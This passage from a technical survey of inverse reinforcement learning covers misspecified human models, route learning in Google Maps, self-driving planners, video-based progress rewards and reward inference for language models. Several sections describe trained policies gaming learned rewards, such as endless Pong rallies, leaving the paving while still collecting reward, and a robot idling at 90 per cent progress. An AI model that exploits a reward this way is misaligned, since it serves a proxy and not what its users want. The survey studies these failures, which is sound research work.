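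They tested both versions on random 14 by 14 grids with six simulated people: an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one who overestimated the chance that a move would succeed, and one who underestimated it. Each also had a variant that chose its actions noisily. The table shows the share of the maximum reward a robot earned by planning with the inferred reward, averaged over each group of six.

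| What the program assumed | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal person, network planner | 87% | 47% |
| Noisily rational person, network planner | 75% | 85% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Planner learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Optimal person, exact planner | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was the safer choice when the program could not know whether the person was noisy. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the errors of the network planner outweighed this benefit. When the person was optimal, the robot earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward with an exact planner and 86.9 per cent with the learned one. That gap matters less because the exact planner did far worse with most of the noisy people. When the program had no known rewards and did not start from an optimal planner, the robot's reward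 was close to zero or negative, as expected from the theorem.

The program needed 8,000 demonstrated policies, each covering a whole grid, far more than any household would provide. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks may also be wrong, since someone who is careful with money can be careless with time.

### What each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors are harmless when data are unlimited. A program may assume one rule for how a reward produces behaviour while the person follows another. The program then finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under its own rule. The error is harmless if this reward is always equivalent to the true one, either in the sense that both have the same best policies or in the stricter sense that both rank all policies in the same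 order.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies matter | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Noisily rational, action by action | Any behaviour in which every action is possible and the best actions are the most frequent | A wrong reliability β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

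The condition in the middle row explains much of the practical success of the noisily rational model. People need not follow the exponential formula, as long as the action they take most often in each state is the best one. Someone who prefers the café but usually gives in at the doughnut shop does not meet this condition.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. For example, suppose a robot can finish a task worth 1 now or one worth 1.5 in two minutes, and the user discounts by 0.9 per minute. The later task is worth 0.81 × 1.5 = 1.215 to the user. If the program assumes a discount factor of 0.5, it must infer a reward of 4.86 for that task to explain the same strength of preference, since 0.25 × 4.86 = 1.215. A robot that then plans with the correct factor of 0.9 would wait up to 15 minutes for the task, while the user would wait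 only 3. Designers often choose the discount factor by habit, and it can rarely be inferred from behaviour.

However, the theorem requires the best policies to be exactly the same. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies, but do not prove it. Restricting the possible rewards can also remove the problem. For example, if only one transition in the environment has a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best. In 2021, Luca Viano and colleagues proposed an algorithm that is more robust to wrong transition probabilities.

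Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much a small error in the human model can change the estimated reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real and assumed action probabilities, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and estimated reward weights. To separate this effect from reward ambiguity, they assumed that a correct human model would identify the true weights.

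Their negative result holds for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. In each case, a person could behave arbitrarily close to the model, in every state and for every reward, and still have true weights so far from the estimate that the squared error exceeds half the largest possible squared distance between two sets of weights.

The flower bed shows how this can happen. The user steers past it at distances of 0.97, 1.02 and 1.05 metres, and the program infers a preference for about 1 metre. But the user might want to pass at 3 metres and follow the assumed bell curve around 3, except for extremely narrow spikes of high probability at exactly those three distances. The spikes are so narrow that they hardly change the overall distribution, yet they make the recorded distances the most likely ones. Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely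 in practice.

Their positive result excludes such spikes. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the weights, which means that it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some constant c. The average squared error of the weights is then at most

(2/c) × the average divergence between the person and the model

where the second average runs over the states that the person visits and uses only the true reward. Improving the human model therefore lowers the limit on the reward's error in proportion.

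Near the fitted courtyard weights, the curvature c is about 0.06. If the model predicts 15, 75 and 10 per cent for a user who really chooses 10, 80 and 10, the divergence is about 0.01. If the same curvature held everywhere, the weights could then be off by up to about 0.6. That is a moderate error for the weight on crossings, −3.12, but a large one for the weight on minutes, −1.04. The limit is weak because short trips and detours are rare, so the choices give little information about some combinations of the two weights.

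The concavity condition fails if raising a reward can make an action less attractive at first and more attractive later. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where this happens. In their experiments on grids and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and with human demonstrations, small errors in the model of the human did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

### Options that the person did not have

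A choice reveals a preference only relative to the alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan's *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studied robots that are wrong about these alternatives, using the formula of Jeon, Milli and Dragan in which a person chooses from a set of options. According to Skalse and Abate, the paper showed that such an error can be catastrophic.

In the courtyard, the error in the inferred reward depends on which option the robot gets wrong. If it wrongly believes that the user also knows a 20-minute route, almost nothing changes, because such a route is already extremely improbable under the fitted reward. But suppose the user has never noticed the gap in the hedge and takes the paved route nine times and the detour once. A robot that believes all three routes were available concludes that the user hates crossing the lawn, although the trips contain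 no information about the user's attitude to grass. If builders had closed both paved routes, a user who dislikes the lawn would still cross it on all ten trips, and a robot unaware of the closure would wrongly infer that the user doesn't mind the grass.

Comparisons avoid much of this problem because the robot presents the options. Some of it remains, as the stop button shows, because a person may choose between two routes while wanting neither.

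### Rewards that predict choices and still fail

An engineer can test a reward learned from comparisons by checking whether it predicts answers left out of training, but a good score doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In 2023 Jeremy Tien and colleagues reported benchmark tasks in which the learned rewards had very low error on held-out comparisons, but policies trained on those rewards did badly. They called this reward misidentification. It got worse when features varied together with the true causes of people's preferences, when answers were noisy, and when information about the state was missing.

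Suppose the paving runs beside a white wall, and the reward network receives two inputs, "on paving" and "near the wall". Every clip the user preferred shows both, so the predicted answers depend only on the sum of the two weights. A fit that penalises large weights makes the two weights equal. It predicts held-out answers perfectly, because those clips come from the same drives. A policy trained on this reward can leave the paving wherever the wall continues without it and still collect half the reward.

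Tien and colleagues found that policies moved away from the behaviour that people had compared, raising the learned reward while the true reward stayed low. The endless Pong rallies in experiments by Christiano and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues fit this pattern. Testing on held-out comparisons cannot detect the problem unless they include behaviour from the trained policy.

### Estimating skill and noticing a wrong model

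People differ in skill, and a program that assumes the wrong level may misinterpret their demonstrations. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, estimated the reward weights and the person's reliability together, using Bayes' theorem and the causal-entropy model. In their simulations, a person steered a mobile robot through areas with traffic rules, such as zones to avoid and roads with a preferred direction. The program received 20 demonstrations and considered 5 to 20 candidate sets of weights, each combined with six levels of skill.

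Estimating both gave errors about a hundredth as large, on average, as fixing either one at a wrong value. Joint estimation worked best for people of high or medium skill. The program could identify a poor operator but needed more demonstrations to estimate how poor, and its estimates were worse when the candidates did not include the true weights. The comparison favours joint estimation because the researchers deliberately chose wrong fixed values. It shows how much error a bad guess about skill causes, but not how often designers guess badly.

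These results seem to conflict with the theorem that a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies intact, but the theorem assumes that the program can compensate by making the whole reward larger or smaller. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues gave all their candidate weights the same total size, which makes skill measurable but prevents this compensation, so an error in β probably has to change the relative sizes of the weights instead.

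An unexpectedly low estimate of reliability can also mean that the model is missing something. In 2020 Andreea Bobu and colleagues used this idea on a robot arm with seven joints. When none of the rewards that the robot could represent explained a demonstration or a push, the estimated reliability fell, and the robot learned less from that input. In the courtyard example, when the weights are scaled to length 1, β is 3.3 with both features but 0.16 with minutes alone, so a robot without a grass sensor would infer that the user chooses almost at random.

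A clumsy user would also have a low β, but the pattern of trips can help show whether the user is clumsy or the robot lacks a feature. The minutes-only model would produce eight or more paved trips out of ten only about once in 230 attempts, so the user is clearly following some rule that the robot's features cannot express. The test does not identify the missing feature, so a person still has to supply it. The test also fails when a wrong feature explains the choices well, as the white wall does.

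The 2026 method of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues avoids modelling how people err, but it requires a measure of how far each person falls short of the best possible performance. Estimating skill and reward together is not a safe way to get that measure if a feature missing from the model makes a careful person look careless.

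## Reward inference with large datasets and pretrained models, 2022 to the present

A robot without a grass sensor could still learn to avoid the lawn if it had a separate reward for every square metre of the courtyard and watched enough people walk around it. Few tasks provide that many examples of behaviour, but route finding does, because navigation apps record millions of trips on maps whose transitions are known.

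### Routes in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, fitted rewards to trips people made while using the app's navigation. Their map had 200 million states, each a road segment, compared with about 300,000 in the Pittsburgh taxi study. They trained on 110 million routes. The average car trip covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 segments.

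Inferring a reward had a practical advantage over cloning drivers' choices. The correct turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going, so a cloned policy has to cover every combination of place and destination. The reward for a road segment is the same for every destination, so a routing service can compute the rewards once, store them, and answer each request with an ordinary search for the best path.

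Training was difficult because the backward pass of the maximum entropy method starts at the destination and each sweep carries information only one segment further out. A trip of 100 segments therefore needs at least 100 sweeps. Barnes and colleagues instead set each place's starting value to the reward of its best route to the destination, which they compute quickly with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. These values are closer to the final answer than the usual starting point, and they made training 16 per cent faster with no loss of accuracy.

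Their main method, receding horizon inverse planning, shortens the computation further. It assumes that a driver weighs all possible routes for the next H segments and takes the single best route after that, so only the first H steps need the slow sweeps. The method is the same as maximum entropy when H is infinite, Ramachandran and Amir's action-based model when H = 1, and maximum margin planning, with the margin absorbed into the reward, when H = 0.

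In the courtyard, maximum entropy gave a 90 per cent probability of heading from the gate to the corner, because two routes continue from the corner. With H = 1, the program counts only the better route, and the probability falls to 89 per cent. The difference is larger on a road map, where thousands of routes may continue from a junction.

A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70 per cent faster than with maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, comparing nearby options and guessing about the rest, but they didn't test this. A finite horizon also avoids the problem of endless loops. They proved that the maximum-entropy fit breaks down when the dominant eigenvalue of the table of exponentiated rewards, excluding the destination, exceeds 1. In the earlier example of a robot with three one-minute loops, the eigenvalue was 1.05.

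The researchers also made training 2.7 times as fast by merging map segments that have only one way out and splitting junctions with many exits. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate model for each. A model from one region did worse in the others, which suggests that routing preferences or the quality of the map data varies from place to place.

### Where the gain came from

Training the final model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor, with the work spread over many machines. On car trips worldwide, its best route matched the driver's route exactly 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with 38.9 per cent for the fastest route and 42.8 per cent for the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The paper reports the gain of 6.8 percentage points over the hand-tuned version as a 15.9 per cent improvement. Measured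 by overlap with the driver's route, the gain was about 3 points. For mopeds and scooters, which the researchers tested only in nine metropolitan areas, exact matches rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent.

Methods were also compared across the nine areas. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for car trips, on which the hand-tuned baseline scored 42.7 per cent.

| Form of the reward | Parameters worldwide | Maximum margin | Action-based | Maximum entropy | Receding horizon |
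|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 42.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Separate weight for each link between segments | 360 million | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Network plus separate weights | 360 million | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

The separate weights added about 4 points, far more than the neural network did. The receding-horizon method beat the next best by 0.2 points, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time for cars and 12 per cent for two-wheelers. As in Pittsburgh, learning from drivers mattered much more than the choice of probability model. The new algorithm's main benefit was to make training on this scale practical.

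Many of the largest weights for individual road links corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the hand-tuned system sent drivers on a long detour. The program learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch. This reward improves the routes, but it doesn't reflect a preference for gated roads. A weight for one link also can't be used to estimate the reward for a newly opened road.

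The data also partly record the app's earlier choices, because people following its directions had usually accepted a route it proposed. Google cannot release the data for privacy reasons, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. All the reported metrics measure agreement with past trips.

### What a travel reward can predict

Transport economists had separately developed the same model as maximum causal entropy. Their recursive logit model, from 2013, treats a journey as a series of choices of the next road and calculates the probabilities with the same recursion. Tran, Bui and Mai reviewed both traditions in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026). They found the strongest evidence in planning on large networks, rewards that depend on context, inference from incomplete trips, and generating daily schedules. They found little evidence on what happens after an actual intervention, or on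 rewards moved from one network to another.

Economists want to predict the effects of a toll or a closed bridge, but a reward that reproduces today's traffic may not be enough to do this. Suppose the learned weight on a bridge is −2. It may combine the effects of a queue, a confusing sign and a map error. If the city introduces a one-euro toll, the weight doesn't show how much a euro matters to drivers. Closing the bridge would also send drivers onto other roads and change the travel times that the reward depends on, so a forecast needs a model of congestion too.

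Later applications have mostly been smaller. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have applied adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to taxi trajectories and to readers of serialised fiction, using the text of each chapter as the state. Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple choice model to imitate a deep one to get weights a planner can interpret, but the simple model inherits whatever the deep one has learned.

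### Inferred rewards on public roads

A self-driving car can't use one weight per place, because other traffic matters most. The usual solution is to generate a limited number of possible manoeuvres and infer a reward that ranks them. *Driving with Style* (2019), an early test of such rewards on a dedicated track, found that learned reward functions led to driving closer to a human's than ones that experts had tuned by hand did.

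Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to city driving. Their planner, built at the self-driving company Motional, works in three stages. A hand-written generator proposes 50 to 150 trajectories that follow the route. A safety filter assumes that other vehicles brake hard, and removes any trajectory that would bring the car within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead if the car followed it for one second and then braked. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the remaining trajectories, and the car follows the highest-scoring one.

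The training uses the maximum-entropy formula, but the partition function sums over only the proposed trajectories, and the proposal closest to the human driver's trajectory serves as the demonstration. The short sum is easy to compute, but the reward is trained only to separate the proposals from one another, so its value is unreliable for a manoeuvre that the generator never proposes. When the researchers used the human's actual trajectory instead of the closest proposal, the comfort score fell from 0.84 to 0.55. When they let a possibly unsafe proposal stand in for the human's trajectory, the share of simulated scenarios with a collision rose from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent.

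The planner learned from about 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas, without lane changes. In 3,000 simulated test scenarios, it collided in about 0.1 per cent with its filter and 0.3 per cent (about 9 scenarios) without it, while a standard car-following formula collided in 0.5 per cent (about 15). The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car. The learned planner stayed closer to the human's path than the formula did, but its ride was less comfortable by the simulator's measure.

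On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter and 6.9 of 8.5 miles with it. Without the filter, the safety driver took over twice because the car did something undesirable. All the other takeovers were in places where the rules required them. Fewer than 20 miles of driving can show that the system works in real traffic, but that is far too few to estimate its crash rate.

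*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaced the generator because many, and sometimes all, of its proposals were inappropriate for the situation. At each half-second step, the car can choose among five changes in acceleration, which gives about 150 billion sequences over eight seconds. The planner explores these with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries promising branches more often, and selects 100 candidates in about 10 milliseconds. A network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving then picks the most human-like candidate.

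The tree search uses a separate reward, written by hand, that penalises collisions, small gaps, harsh movements and departures from the speed limit. Tomov and colleagues write that the search mainly handled safety and progress while the inferred reward mainly handled comfort, though each also helped with the other's role. They tested the planner on more than 500 miles of public roads around Las Vegas, where the car followed its lane and controlled only its speed, and reported that it had the best overall balance among the planners compared. All the road evidence comes from one company's tests of its own system. It supports using an inferred reward to choose among acceptable manoeuvres, but the planner did not rely on one to keep the car safe.

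A better-known result comes from a system that Yiren Lu and colleagues built in 2023. It combined imitation with reinforcement learning and had 38 per cent fewer safety failures than imitation alone, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Its simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road was written by hand, so the result supports practice in simulation but provides little evidence about inferred rewards.

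### Reward models that watch video

A robot arm in a kitchen doesn't have a road map or millions of recorded trips to learn from. Since 2024, many researchers have turned to networks pretrained on images and text. These networks take a video of the robot and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and estimate how much of the task is done or whether the robot succeeded.

Generative Value Learning (GVL), which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training on robots. It shows a vision-language model the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks for the percentage of the task completed in each. The frames are shuffled because a model that sees them in their original order tends to give steadily rising percentages whatever they show. Across more than 300 real robot tasks, Ma and colleagues tested whether the estimates put the frames back in the right order.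 Engineers can use the estimates to discard poor recordings or to give the better parts of the data more weight in training. The test relies on successful videos, in which later frames are usually closer to the goal, so a good score doesn't show that the model can recognise a failure.

ReWiND (2025), from a group that includes Erdem Bıyık, trains a small network on a few demonstrations per task to predict what fraction of the video has passed at each frame, as a measure of progress. The demonstrations contain no failures, so ReWiND creates some by playing part of a video backwards, so that a robot that has picked up a cup appears to put it down again, and lowering the progress target as it does. It also pairs videos with the wrong instruction and sets their progress to zero. The robot then practises a new task without new demonstrations, using the network's progress estimate as its reward.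 The group reports that practice improved a pretrained two-armed robot's success about fivefold.

Elapsed time is a crude measure of progress. In the courtyard, the paved route and the detour share their first minute. A robot at the corner has completed a third of a 3-minute trip or a fifth of a 5-minute trip, so the same place gets two different progress labels. In *SARM*, Qianzhong Chen and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem on long tasks by dividing each demonstration into stages and measuring progress within each stage. They used the estimates to favour the better parts of the data in behaviour cloning. Their robot succeeded in 83 per cent of attempts to fold a flat T-shirt and 67 per cent of attempts to fold a crumpled one, compared with 8 and 0 per cent for ordinary behaviour cloning.

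RECAP, the method behind Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, uses a similar network differently. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and the network learns to predict, from the camera images and the instruction, how much longer the robot will need to finish, with a large penalty for failure. If the attempt goes better after an action than the network predicted, the program labels that action as good. The policy trains on all the data with these labels as an extra input, and at run time it always receives the label "good". Physical Intelligence tested RECAP on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, it more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

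None of these models infers a reward in the original sense of inverse reinforcement learning, which compares what a person did with what the person could have done. Progress models make no such comparison. A model trained on elapsed time would learn from the ten courtyard trips that progress is fastest across the lawn, at 50 per cent in the first minute, and the user's nine trips on the paving would not lower that estimate. Such a model learns from demonstrations what the finished task looks like, while the reward in RECAP comes from the people who label success.

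Tony Lee and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested how accurately leading vision-language models scored real robot videos and found that none did well on every kind of task. Most robot datasets contain few failures, so they made artificial ones by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. Smaller models trained with these added failures scored short tasks more accurately than much larger general models. When used to train a real robot, their model led to better policies than a commercial alternative, but worse ones than rewards provided by people.

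### Progress as a hint or as a goal

A wrong estimate of progress does more harm in some uses than in others. If a robot receives its estimated progress as a reward at every step, it can collect 9 by waiting at 90 per cent for ten steps, while finishing the task earns 1 and ends the trial. If it receives only the change in progress, waiting earns nothing. This is potential shaping, with progress as the potential.

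Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, build their method on this fact. The language model GPT-4o reads a description of the task and of the variables in the simulator. It breaks the task into stages and writes a short program, Φ, that computes progress from those variables. The reward for each step is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus if the task has succeeded

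By the shaping theorem, a poor potential function Φ can slow learning but cannot change the best policy, provided that the bonus is correct and Φ is zero at the end of every trial. If Φ were not zero there, then with γ = 1 a trial that ended when the robot dropped the cup at 90 per cent progress would still earn a total bonus of 0.9. On two simulated tasks, lifting a peg upright and picking an object out of a hole, this method nearly always succeeded, while earlier methods succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time. The simulator supplies the object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate.

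A language model can also write the whole reward. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model write small pieces of reward code, train simulated robots on weighted sums of these pieces, and keep the pieces whose rewards rise and fall with performance. If a round of changes makes the results worse, the program returns to the previous set. Over 17 simulated tasks, the method beat earlier ones by 25.2 per cent on locomotion and 6.6 per cent on manipulation. Liu and colleagues object that inverse reinforcement learning requires much human effort and generalises poorly across tasks. Their method needs no demonstrations, but someone must still supply a measure of performance, which demonstrations were meant to make unnecessary.

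### Inferring a goal from one demonstration

Pretraining can also support inference in the original sense. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, train a simulated robot without demonstrations or rewards. The program proposes states the robot has seldom visited, and the robot learns to reach them. When a person then gives a single demonstration, the program infers the goal state, and the robot uses the policy it has already learned to reach it, without further training.

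The candidate rewards are limited to "reach state g", which turns inverse reinforcement learning into a choice among goals. As in the prediction of taxi drivers' destinations, Bayes' theorem gives each goal g, after a demonstration τ, a probability proportional to

P(g) × exp(R_g(τ)) / Z_g

where R_g(τ) is the demonstration's total reward under that goal. Z_g is large for a goal that almost any trajectory reaches, so dividing by it discounts rewards that the person would have collected anyway.

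Suppose a demonstration scores 2 for the goal "middle of the courtyard" and 1.5 for "the shed". Routes to other places pass through the middle, so log Z is 1.8 for the middle and only 0.3 for the shed. The middle is the more likely goal if Z is left out, at 62 per cent, but including Z makes the shed more likely, at 73 per cent. Wantlin and colleagues proved that one earlier family of methods, which matches the places a demonstrator visits and leaves out Z, systematically infers the wrong intention.

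Computing Z for every goal is hard, so they train a network during practice to guess the goal from a trajectory, using attempts whose goals the program set itself. They report better imitation than earlier methods on simulated control tasks, including some whose reward isn't a single goal. Rewards limited to goals leave out much of what people care about on the way. The delivery robot's user always wants it to reach the door, and the lawn matters only to the choice of route. A goal could express a preference about the lawn only if the state recorded whether the robot had crossed the grass.

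### Language models

Researchers applied the mathematics to language models with little change. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, an action chooses the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition appends it to the text. The transitions are therefore certain and known, which removes one of the main obstacles in robotics, but the reward is missing.

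The reward would be hard to fit from demonstrations alone, because the partition function sums over every possible reply, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ replies of 100 tokens. A comparison of two replies needs only two terms, so developers could use the method of Christiano and colleagues almost unchanged, with replies in place of video clips.

When reinforcement learning then improves the language model on the learned reward, it usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. If λ is the weight on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π₀, the best policy for a given prompt is

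π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where y is a reply and r its reward. This is the formula of Boularias and colleagues, with the original language model as the baseline. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves it for the reward:

r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z

Z is the same for two replies to one prompt, so it cancels out of the comparison between them. The program can therefore fit the policy to people's comparisons without a separate reward network. Suppose λ is 1, the original model gives each of two replies a probability of 0.3, and the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.2. The ratios of new to original probability are 2 and 0.67, so the implied probability that a person prefers the first reply is 75 per cent.

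Sun and van der Schaar claim that developers must build neural reward models from human data, because qualities such as helpfulness have no external measure like winning a game. They extend the claim to mathematics, where a rule can check an answer only after someone supplies the correct one. That extension is a stretch, because a list of correct answers is very different from a model of what people want, and their survey contrasts mathematics and coding, which have rule-based rewards, with most other tasks. The survey's table also lists learning from preferences separately from inverse reinforcement learning. Both methods use the noisily rational model but learn from different data, and reward learning for language models has relied mostly on preferences.

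Other researchers have tried to infer the reward used to train an existing language model. This should be easy for anyone who has both the original and the trained model, as long as training reached the optimum. They can compute the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a reply, and the formula for r(y) then gives the reward up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. Without the original model, they can't tell whether a reply is common because training on the reward made it more likely or because it was already common before training.

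In *Insights from the Inverse*, Jared Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained to avoid toxic text. The best reward they recovered agreed with human preferences 80.4 per cent of the time, and training new models on the recovered rewards reduced toxicity about as much as the original training or more. They also found that quite different rewards explained the same model. Toxicity is a favourable test case because it is a single property that a classifier can detect. Commercial assistants are trained on many rewards at once, and their developers seldom publish the original model.
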